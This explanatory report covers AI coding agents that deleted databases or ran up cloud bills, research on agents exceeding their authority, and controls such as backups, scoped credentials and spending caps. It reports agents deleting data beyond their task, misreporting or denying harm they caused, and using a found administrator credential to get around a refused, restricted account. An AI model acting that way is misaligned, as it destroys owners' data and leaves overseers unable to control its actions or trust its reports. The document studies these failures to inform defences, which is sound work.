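Railway restored all the data. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another location for every customer, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Railway published soon after the incident. The data had looked lost partly because the request had also hidden the backups.

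Crane complains that every Railway credential gives full control. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that this one had the widest access available, covering the whole account, and that the company also offered credentials limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. But most of these options limit only where a credential works. If Crane needed to manage the live product's domains, a credential limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway did offer finer permissions, but for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

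Railway's account confirms the request, the credential's scope and the recovery. Crane is the only source for the staging job, the mismatch and the effect on customers. The evidence for the agent's motive is even weaker. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but the rule the model quoted forbids destructive commands in Git and doesn't mention cloud storage.

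When a model explains an earlier action, it generates new text that may not describe what caused the action. Wang and colleagues don't accept such explanations as evidence, because agents often misreport what they did. In their experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. The PocketOS agent's guess about staging is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

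### What the three cases share

Lemkin had ordered a freeze, Grigorev had asked for only duplicates to be removed, and Crane had written safety rules for the project. None of these instructions stopped the agent from deleting data. Kaya and colleagues observe that the data was recovered from a layer the agent couldn't reach.

The owners couldn't reach that layer easily either. Lemkin believed the agent when it said the data couldn't be restored, Grigorev had to pay for a higher support tier, and Crane had never heard of the disaster backups. Their recoveries depended on decisions that a provider had made for other reasons, such as protecting against a data center fire.

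We can't tell from three famous recoveries how often recovery succeeds. Wang and colleagues examined 72 incidents with real-world harm. In 32 of them, the harm was mainly lost data, and many of the data's owners had no cloud provider to ask for help.

### A database experiment

Kaya and colleagues tested what determines the damage when an agent makes a mistake in a database. In the first part of their study, a script rather than a model made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or changing every row, in four widely used database systems. The researchers then tried to recover the data with the tools each system provides.

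Without prepared backups, most mistakes caused permanent loss: 17 of the 21 applicable mistakes in PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 in MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 in SQLite. With the minimum backup that each system's documentation recommends, no mistake caused permanent loss in any of the four.

That is an easy test because the researchers made the backup just before the mistake, with no legitimate work in between. A real firm would also have to recover whatever it had added since its last backup, which some systems can do by replaying a log of changes. Even in this test, restoring MySQL or MariaDB did not remove any new administrator account that the mistake had created.

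The second part used live agents in nine systems, with 9,468 main trials. The agents had tasks with a hidden hazard, such as clearing out test data stored near live data or freeing space on a nearly full disk. Every fiftieth row in each set of live data was a protected marker, and a trial counted as a loss if a marker was still missing or wrongly altered after the recovery attempt. The agents had either the standard setup, which often gave them administrator powers, or a restricted account based on the documentation's advice. The table gives the number of trials with permanent loss, out of 432 in each setup.

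| System | Any protected rows, standard setup | Any protected rows, restricted account | Original rows, standard setup | Original rows, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
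| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | No user accounts | 27 | No user accounts |

In the standard setup, permanent loss ranged from none in Cassandra to about 15% of trials in MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra lost nothing because it takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table, not because the agents using it were more careful. They destroyed protected rows in 62 trials, and the snapshots restored everything.

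The other figures should be read with more caution. In 215 of the 392 trials with loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and the originals survived. Most of those trials came from one task, which told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. The columns for original rows exclude these cases, but the researchers added that measure, along with the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse, after seeing the first results.

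Some of the losses came from the experiment's setup. MySQL normally keeps a log that can help rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the data with the log switched off and cleared the log before each trial. In Valkey, they put the live data in the database that every new connection uses by default, so 23 of the 57 losses came from a command meant for the test data. Another administrator might have set up either system differently and lost less data.

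The restricted account prevented all loss of original rows in Valkey and Kafka, where it blocked the commands that had caused nearly all of that loss. It made almost no difference to this loss in PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, because an application needs permission to delete individual rows and the agent could use that permission too. In the disk-space task, when PostgreSQL or MySQL blocked an attempt to empty or remove a table, some agents deleted rows from it instead.

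Some agents also got around the restriction by using an administrator's credential that the researchers had left in a table of application settings. In 106 trials with a restricted account, the credential appeared in something the agent read. The agent used it in 24 of those trials, usually after the system had refused a request, and in most of the 24 it was trying to make a change that the task required. The PocketOS agent used the domain credential in much the same way.

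These results come from small open models that ran on one laptop, most of them with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks in Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, so a more capable agent might do less damage there, or more. In the standard setup, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models, about as wide a range as across the nine systems, so the study doesn't show that the database matters more than the model.

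Kaya and colleagues make the database tool LibreDB Studio, and nobody outside the project checked the program that scored the trials. But they published their seven hypotheses in advance, and only three met the standard they had set.

### Backup separation and delayed deletion

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credential can't delete it. PocketOS kept its backups on the volume they were supposed to protect. The DataTalks.Club snapshots were tied to the database and were deleted with it. In the experiment, the backup table was stored beside the originals under the same account, and agents deleted it to save space. All of these copies would have helped after a corrupted file or a bad update, but a single broad deletion could remove both the copy and the original.

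Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including some in a separate storage service that retains earlier versions of deleted files. Each night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. He had never tested the whole process of restoring a backup before the incident. He also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, although he notes that someone with enough access can switch it off.

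Providers can also delay deletion. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel. Deletions through the API took effect at once. In a separate post, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's software creates the delay by marking the volume and scheduling its deletion. Railway had therefore already built the protection that PocketOS needed, but had not applied it to the API, which an agent was most likely to use.

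After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. Tom's Hardware read the company's explanation as an admission of some responsibility. The delay can cause confusion. A customer in the Railway forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted* saw that volumes were still listed after deletion, assumed the requests had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, but repeating a deletion request does far less harm than carrying it out too soon.

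A delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane told Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. For a firm that closed on Friday afternoon and reopened on Monday, the same delay would have run out on Sunday. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, and the researchers tried to recover theirs within seconds. If an agent deletes records that people consult once a year, neither delay is likely to help. (The developer with the oversized Azure database took six months to notice a monthly charge.)

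Delays also don't protect against changes that leave the data in place but make it wrong. The one permanent loss in Cassandra came from an agent that overwrote rows, which doesn't trigger a snapshot. To undo an overwrite, the owner needs an older copy and preferably a log of later changes. With both, PostgreSQL can restore the database to the moment before the mistake. Restoring a plain copy of a SQLite file loses everything added since the copy was made.

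### How often agents exceed their task

The three deletions are extreme examples of a more common failure, in which an agent does what its owner asked but also does something the owner never authorized. Al Hasan and Biswas found many such cases among the 547 safety failures they collected from GitHub. Of these, 170 involved data loss, and they rated 326 as high or critical in severity. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely reported that it had restored the file.

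Unlike such reports, controlled tests can measure a rate, but the result depends heavily on what the researchers ask the agent to do.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to vague instructions. They took 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project, and wrote 32 versions of each, which made 2,208 prompts. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Three coding products, tested in five combinations of product and model, ran the jobs without asking for approval.

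In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including the many in which the agent asked a question or did nothing, the range is 27% to 46%. The study's abstract mistakenly gives the higher range as a share of all runs.

Vague targets caused the most failures. When the prompt named one exact target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase like "the old one" and several things matched, this fell to 9%. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Many of the prompts were vague on purpose and the models were mostly small, so these results overstate the risk for a careful owner with a current model. The more worrying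 result is that the agents were barely more cautious around shared or live systems, because an owner might expect them to take more care there.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary requests that they could complete without exceeding their authority. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained junk and the only copy of a live system's passwords. The researchers ran 500 such scenarios with four products and several models, for a total of about 7,500 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something unauthorized, for the three models they tested in every product.

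| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Sonnet model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues attribute to OpenHands's tendency to stop and ask whether it should continue. A person who checked 50 runs found that about a quarter of those the scoring had flagged as unauthorized were acceptable, and all of these errors were in one type of scenario.

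Telling the agent what it was allowed to touch helped. In 76 matched scenarios with Claude Code, removing that statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The researchers had picked those scenarios by hand. In the larger and more varied set, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, so stating limits clearly probably helps less in general than the first comparison suggests.

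A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found unauthorized actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. The study deliberately retested agents in the kinds of scenario where an agent had already overstepped, so the figure is useful for finding weaknesses but too high as an estimate for everyday work. The product accounted for 56% of the variation in rates and the model for 21%. The highest rate, 57.2%, came from OpenHands with the model GLM-5, although OpenHands had been the most cautious product in the earlier study. A product that is safe with one model and set of tasks may therefore be unsafe with others.

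### The model or the permissions

People who blame the model can point out that nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete anything or to search other files for a credential. A careful employee would have asked first. If models learned to ask first, owners would lose less data, whatever permissions the agents had.

Models appear to be improving. On 63 of the rebuilt incidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models Wang and colleagues tested earlier. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran ten rebuilt cases of destructive actions three times each and caused harm in only one of the ten. In the Replit case, both stopped and asked for permission.

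The case both products failed shows why better judgment may not be enough. The agent had to copy files and remove the originals. The originals were placeholders for files stored online, and the copies were empty but still passed the user's own check. Both products destroyed the files in every run.

The people involved mostly blame the setup. Crane, who stresses that he was paying for a flagship model, directs most of his anger at Railway and Cursor. Grigorev blames himself for relying on the agent and on untested backups, and Tom's Hardware also attributed the DataTalks.Club loss to improper supervision. Railway has an obvious interest in blaming the agent, and Abdelwahab does say that the agent misread its task, but the company also changed its API.

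The strongest evidence for this view is Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice of incident to rebuild explained 75% of the variation in harm, while the choice of model explained only 2%. Those percentages depend on what they compared. The incidents were very different, while the five models were all recent and fairly capable. Adding much weaker models would probably have increased the model's share, since some older models repeated mistakes that the five avoided.

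The same researchers looked for causes in 208 harmful sessions by changing one thing at a time just before the harmful step. In 63 sessions the task itself had called for the step, and in 53 the agent hadn't seen the hazard (some sessions fall in both groups). An owner could have prevented many of these with a clearer task or a safer setup. In 42 others, the agent had seen the warning and went ahead anyway. It's fair to blame the model for those, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of them.

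Repeating a rule to the agent barely helped in the incidents that the models reproduced most often, where harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. Adding a note after each tool result that named the danger and its consequence worked better. Harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but remained as high as 62% with other models. Whoever writes the note also has to know about the danger, and Crane didn't know that his credential could delete a volume.

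The model influences how often an agent tries something destructive, the agent's credentials determine whether the attempt succeeds, and backups determine whether the owner can undo it. The evidence is strongest for backups, which eliminated permanent loss in the scripted experiment however bad the mistake was. They are also the part an owner can test in advance. But they can't prevent an outage. DataTalks.Club was offline for a day even though AWS had a complete copy of its data, and PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday without their bookings.

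## Which limits on permissions and spending work

A firm with a separate backup can restore a deleted database, but it can recover money only if the provider agrees. AWS reduced the DN42 operator's bill, but the operator still owed $1,894. Spending controls are therefore more useful the earlier they act. The earliest refuse a request before it costs anything. Others stop a run partway or alert the owner within minutes, and the slowest rely on billing data that can arrive a day after the spending.

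### The gap between an action and its cost

When an agent starts a machine or calls a model on AWS, the request appears within minutes in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. The cost can take up to 24 hours to appear, according to InfoQ. AWS Budgets, which notifies owners when spending passes a threshold, uses this delayed cost data. Its alerts don't stop spending, and a hard limit needs an additional control, according to AWS re:Post, the company's technical advice forum. An owner can set a budget to trigger a rule that denies further requests, but the rule also takes effect late. One practitioner cited by InfoQ estimated that a thief could keep spending for hours before the rule took effect, long enough to run up the whole $14,000 that a three-person agency was charged.

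An owner's loss before a control takes effect is roughly:

spending rate × (delay before the cost appears + time until someone acts)

The table applies this to the daily charges in four cases:

| Case | Charges per day | Loss in 10 minutes | In 1 hour | In 1 day | In 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized Azure database | $13 | $0.09 | $0.54 | $13 | $39 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531 | $45 | $272 | $6,531 | $19,593 |
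| Agency's stolen keys | $14,000 | $97 | $583 | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| Large LLMjacking case | $100,000 | $694 | $4,167 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Google's Gemini billing data can lag by about ten minutes. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a control with a one-hour delay that AWS customers can build themselves from detailed billing records. AWS's delay plus a weekend comes to three days. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of an alert that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday.

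The table assumes steady spending, but a thief may do most of the damage in the first few minutes. It also shows that speed matters little in the Azure case. The developer didn't notice the charge for six months, and checking the price before renting the database would have helped more than any alarm.

### Restrictions on the request itself

A restriction on what a credential permits can block a request immediately, because the service does not need to know what the request would cost. The keys in the $14,000 theft worked for every model on Bedrock, although the agency's chatbot used only Haiku. If the keys had been limited to Haiku, the thieves could have run only cheap models.

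Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described that theft, recommends a service control policy for rented machines. This is a rule that AWS applies to a whole account, whatever the credentials in it allow. It can block large machine types and leave small ones available. With such a policy in place, AWS would have refused the DN42 agent's request for five 48-processor machines.

The agent might still have run up a large bill by starting many small machines, so an owner also needs to limit the number of machines. In Kaya and colleagues' database experiment, some agents that couldn't empty a table worked around this by deleting its rows. Providers set such quotas for most services, and KodeKloud, which teaches cloud computing, says a default quota is often the only thing that stops a bug from running up an enormous bill.

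InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account. The owner can then ban large machines in that account without hindering engineers who need them for the company's main database. The agent also gets its own bill and log, and the owner can close its account without stopping anything else. This separation fails if the agent can find credentials for other accounts. The PocketOS agent deleted a production volume using a credential from a file unrelated to its task.

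Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can spend money, but not how fast. At Anthropic's standard token limits, a thief can spend $16 a minute on Claude Opus 5.5, so a credential that expires after an hour puts about $960 at risk, and a key with Anthropic's shortest preset lifetime, three hours, puts $2,880 at risk. In the Stony Brook experiment with decoy keys, thieves left the OpenAI keys unused for weeks, by which time a short-lived credential would have expired, but a bot tested one of the AWS keys within eight seconds.

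Short-lived credentials don't limit the owner's own agent, which gets a new credential whenever the old one expires. A thief who still controls the machine can do the same. Unit 42 therefore also recommends network restrictions, so that a credential copied from a company's systems doesn't work from a relay.

### A vault that makes the call

A vault adds the credential to a request outside the agent's environment, so the agent never holds it. Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's vault in two experiments on September 27, 2026, one with a connection to FRED, an economic data service, and the other with a connection to GitHub. They decided in advance what would count as passing each of the 16 checks.

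The tests had to show that the vault supplied the credential where it should, and that it didn't leak it. A test environment with no internet access would leak nothing, but it would be useless. So the agent's code requested the details of the signed-in GitHub user, and GitHub returned them, although the code contained no credential.

The code found no credential in 20 environment variables or at 12 common storage locations. It also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, which would have exposed any attached credential, but none appeared in the replies. OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated while the GitHub connection was active, so the vault wasn't attaching the GitHub credential to every request. The code also couldn't reach the internal addresses where programs on AWS and Google machines get role credentials.

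All 16 checks passed, but the FRED connection didn't work. FRED requires the key in the web address of the request, and someone had set the vault to put it in a header, a separate field, so FRED rejected the request. Nothing leaked, so Kenney and colleagues count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome. Passing all 16 checks therefore doesn't show that the agent could do its job, and in one of the two experiments it couldn't have.

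The researchers chose the checks themselves and ran them once, on their own company's account. They didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address or when an attacker controls the approved service. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts credentials or isolates customers from one another. They acknowledge that so few checks can't establish a failure rate.

They estimate that the vault reduces the risk of a thief reusing a long-lived credential from 20 to 8 on their 25-point scale. But the vault doesn't limit spending, so an agent that can call an expensive model through it can keep doing so all night.

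### A budget for each run

Checks on single requests can miss harm that builds up over a run. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that places a series of orders, each below the amount that needs approval, while nothing tracks the total. AWS's AgentCore service lets developers limit the steps, time and tokens of each agent run. Step limits are easy to set but control cost only loosely, because one step can cost far more than another.

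Microsoft's TokenOps measures budgets in dollars. Before each model call, it calculates the most the call could cost. It can do this because the program already has the input and can limit the output. Suppose the shop's agent has spent 80 cents of a one-dollar budget, and its next call to Opus 5.5 has 12,000 input tokens and may produce up to 32,000 output tokens. The input costs up to 4.8 cents and the output up to 64 cents, so the call could cost 68.8 cents when only 20 cents are left. The program can either limit the output to 7,600 tokens, which fits the budget exactly, or end the run.

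The engineers' first version had a serious bug. In their test, two agents worked on the same task in separate processes and each kept its own count of the spending, so the pair could spend $4 on a $2 budget while every check passed. The engineers fixed this by giving both agents one shared record. By default, though, TokenOps reads a local copy of the record and updates the shared one after the call, so agents that call at the same moment may still exceed the budget slightly. A strict check avoids this but adds a short wait before every call.

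When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps can switch to a cheaper model and tell the agent to answer from what it already has, instead of stopping the run. In 27 trials, the average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents without TokenOps to 1.4 cents with it. The number of runs that succeeded within the budget rose from 18 to 26.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because a run without TokenOps that found the right answer but cost too much would count as a failure. That measure favors a system built to keep costs down. The engineers also acknowledge that their system can't determine whether the spending produced a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' checks on the context before each call have better support, because the researchers tested them against deliberate attacks.

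The Microsoft engineers argue that a monthly cap on an API key can't stop a runaway agent because the total is known only afterward. They are right about caps that depend on late billing data, but they overstate the problem with newer caps, which act within minutes or before the request. Even a fast-acting monthly cap, though, lets a single bad run use up the whole month's allowance and doesn't show which run was responsible.

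### Alerts and hard caps

An alert on activity arrives sooner than an alert on spending. InfoQ suggests using CloudTrail events to trigger a warning when someone launches a large machine, calls a model or builds services from a template. The DN42 operator could have received such a warning within minutes of the first launch. This kind of alert works well in an account where these events are rare, but a firm that calls models all day would have to look for an unusual number of calls.

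On Bedrock, an owner can also have a program count tokens in the model logs and attach a rule that denies further calls. KodeKloud says this works in near real time. But it depends on the logs, and by September 2024 some LLMjackers were already turning them off.

A spending alert only sends a notice, while a hard cap stops paid requests. Customers have often mistaken one for the other, partly because they enter a monthly amount for both and partly because OpenAI changed what its setting did.

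When OpenAI introduced project limits in May 2024, it stated on its settings page that requests above the limit "will be rejected" (Willison, 2024). It later described the same kind of budget as a soft threshold, with requests that "continue to be processed without interruption", according to wording quoted in a thread on its forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. In October 2025, the Hacker News user ea016 complained in *Tell HN* that the owner of a leaked key on the highest tier could now lose up to $200,000 a month. Torii, a software company, dates the removal of hard caps to 2026 and their return to July 22 of that year. The removal date is hard to reconcile with ea016's earlier complaint.

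### What the four providers offer

By December 2026, AWS, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered some kind of hard cap:

| Control | On by default? | Delay | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | No | Up to a day | Sends a notice, or triggers a rule the owner has prepared |
| AWS project spend limit | No | Unclear | AWS pauses the project and stops its resources |
| Amazon Bedrock Gateway | No | Checks before each request | Alerts the owner or refuses requests |
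| Gemini API tier cap | Yes | Unclear | Google pauses every project on the billing account |
| Gemini API project cap | No | Up to about 10 minutes | Google pauses the project, though long jobs may continue |
| Google Cloud spend cap | No | Not instant | Google refuses new requests to one service |
| OpenAI usage limit | Yes | Unclear | OpenAI refuses requests |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | No | Not instant | OpenAI refuses requests |
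| Anthropic tier cap | Yes | None stated | Anthropic refuses requests |
| Anthropic customer-set limit | No | None stated | Anthropic refuses requests |

AWS didn't announce spend limits for projects until September 2026, and its documentation still describes them as available to a limited number of customers. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the whole project, including rented machines, which most other caps don't cover. An owner can also choose early controls that block new machines as spending approaches the limit.

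Bedrock Gateway followed on December 1. Amazon says it gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and enforces it "before a request ever gets to the model", in the words of Matt Garman, the head of AWS (quoted in Goldstuck, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). Companies can choose to receive an alert instead of having requests stopped, so a budget isn't necessarily a cap. The budget also covers only requests that pass through the gateway, so it doesn't apply if a stolen credential can call the models directly.

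Google caps monthly spending on the Gemini API according to an account's payment history, from $250 for a new paying customer to $100,000 or more (*Billing*). Customers can add lower caps for each project, but Google warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may exceed them, so these caps are weakest for the kind of use most likely to get out of control. New customers usually also pay in advance, and when the balance reaches zero, every key on the billing account stops working. Usage that Google hasn't yet counted can still push the balance below zero, and the customer pays the difference with the next purchase.

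The second system, for Google Cloud as a whole, dates from July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project. Only four services are eligible, and ordinary machine rental isn't one of them, so this cap wouldn't have stopped a scan like the DN42 agent's. When a cap is reached, Google still completes requests that have already started and bills for them. If an owner lifts a cap to restore service, the cap applies again that month only if the owner also raises the amount.

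In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a refund request on Google's forum, the owner of a small project reports setting a monthly Gemini API limit of €600 and reaching €1,006.55 in May 2026. If the whole excess built up within the ten minutes Google estimates the cap takes to act, the project was spending about €40 a minute. Otherwise, the cap took longer. The post doesn't include enough information to tell which happened.

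According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly limit blocks requests only after the owner turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Owners can set a hard limit for the whole organization or for a project, and OpenAI's list of error codes includes a code for a limit on a single API key. OpenAI expects spending to exceed the limit only slightly. It also assigns each organization a separate usage limit, which rises as the customer spends more.

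Anthropic's default spending caps are $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, depending on the customer's tier, and customers with negotiated terms have no default cap. At the lowest tier, a thief running Opus 5.5 at full speed would reach the cap in about half an hour. At the $200,000 tier, where higher token limits would allow spending of $80 a minute, it would take about 42 hours. A default cap therefore protects a new customer much better than an established one. Anthropic also limits how fast an organization's use of a model can grow from minute to minute, which would slow a thief at first.

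An Anthropic customer can set a lower limit for the organization or for a workspace, a division of its account. The default workspace's limit may not count or stop usage by agents that Anthropic hosts or by people who sign in to Claude Code with a company account. Only the organization's limit covers both. Claude Enterprise, a subscription for companies, had no preset limit in March 2026, when the Japanese firm Classmethod found the setting at "Unlimited".

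All of these caps share two weaknesses. First, each provider can count only its own charges, as Torii points out, so an owner who uses three providers needs three caps and can lose the total of all three. Second, somebody has the power to remove each cap. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* describes how a program with an administrator's key can delete the organization's limit, and Unit 42 has found that thieves with privileged accounts remove billing limits and switch off alerts. A cap protects against an agent or a thief only if their credential can't change or remove it.

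### The dispute over defaults

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that paid services should cut customers off at a set amount unless they tick a box to accept unlimited charges. Coding agents make it easy to start software that spends money, and a warning email won't stop the spending while the owner is asleep. Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail, but expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This is a guess, as Willison doesn't cite a survey.

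Some customers don't want mandatory billing caps. When Google announced them for the Gemini API, one customer, Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, asked on its forum why Google couldn't "just charge us and let us pay". OpenAI also warns that a hard limit can interrupt a live service.

Both sides describe a loss that lasts until someone responds, either charges for unwanted use if there is no cap or an outage if there is one. The worse loss is the one that costs the customer more per hour. A large retailer that takes $50,000 an hour through an agent would lose far more from an outage than from a thief spending $4,167 an hour. The agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month would have lost almost nothing from a few hours without its chatbot. This favors Willison's proposal, because the customers who would lose the most from an outage are also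 the most likely to have staff who know to tick the box.

Outages tend to attract attention faster than charges because users complain, but a scheduled job that fails overnight may not be noticed as quickly. Some errors are also easy to misread. Anthropic returns the same general error type when a customer reaches the monthly tier cap as when the customer sends requests too quickly. If the cap is the cause, a host program that only retries will keep failing until the next month or until someone raises the cap.

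An attacker can also use a spending cap to shut a service down. A denial-of-wallet attack, which runs up the owner's bill, becomes a denial of service once spending reaches the limit the owner set. At the average cost in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, about 610 attacked sessions would use up a $500 budget. A thief with a stolen key could use it up in half an hour on the first day of the month, and every program under the same cap would stop. Without a cap, the service would stay up and the owner would pay for the attack. No setting avoids both outcomes, but smaller caps reduce the damage an attacker can do either way.

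The shop owner might limit the agent's own key to $15 a day and each run to $1, and keep an overall cap of $500 a month. A thief with the key could then spend at most about $15 a day, the website's other programs would keep working, and the agent could run again the next morning. One provider's settings may not cover all of this. For example, OpenAI's key limits are monthly, while Anthropic's spend limits can be daily or weekly but apply to users, workspaces or the organization rather than individual keys. Bedrock Gateway's budgets for users and applications serve a similar purpose in larger companies. The host program usually has to enforce the limit for each run.

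A Gemini customer's *Feature Request* calls the ten-minute delay an unacceptable risk and claims it could cost thousands of dollars. At the fastest rate in the table of losses, ten minutes costs about $700, so losing thousands would require an account with unusually high rate limits. Even $700 may be too much for a student. Prepayment partly solves the problem, provided the owner doesn't allow unlimited automatic top-ups. Google lets customers cap them for this reason.

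Storage is the hardest case for a default cap. A provider can stop charging for model calls by refusing them, but data takes up space for as long as it exists. Google Cloud keeps stored data and continues to bill for it, so the owner's costs can exceed the cap. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary of changes to AWS's terms, indicates that AWS may permanently close a project that reaches its limit if the owner doesn't reactivate it, and may delete the data. An owner who ignores the warnings could therefore lose a database over a few hundred dollars in charges.

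### Experiments and practitioners' judgment

Researchers have tested only a few of these controls, and the most common advice has the least experimental support:

| Control | When it acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions in a database | Before the request | Experiment in nine database systems, with mixed results |
| Vault | Before the request | 16 checks by the company that sells it |
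| Limits on machines and models, separate accounts | Before the request | Practitioners' judgment after incidents |
| Short-lived credentials | Before the request | Practitioners' judgment, and some evidence on when thieves use keys |
| Checks before each model call | During the run | Experiments with recorded and live attacks, and 27 trials of TokenOps |
| Alerts on activity logs | Within minutes | Practitioners' judgment |
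| Hard caps | From before the request to minutes after the spending | Providers' documentation and customers' reports |
| Budgets based on AWS billing data | Up to a day later | Known delay, and incidents in which the owner learned too late |

The advice can be right even without experiments to support it. If AWS denies large machines to an account, no agent in that account can rent one. But we don't know what the agent would do next. InfoQ concludes that existing controls would have blocked the requests behind both the DN42 scan and the $14,000 theft. That is probably true of the requests made in those cases, but a thief or a persistent agent would have tried others.

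In the database experiment, restricted accounts made little difference wherever agents could do the same damage with permissions they needed. Spending limits could be tested in a similar way, by giving agents a task that is likely to lead them to rent too much computing power, in accounts with and without limits on machine types, and comparing the bills. Kenney and colleagues propose running an existing prompt injection benchmark, such as AgentDojo, against an agent that uses a vault. They consider this the most valuable extension of their work because it would replace their estimate of the remaining risk with a measurement.
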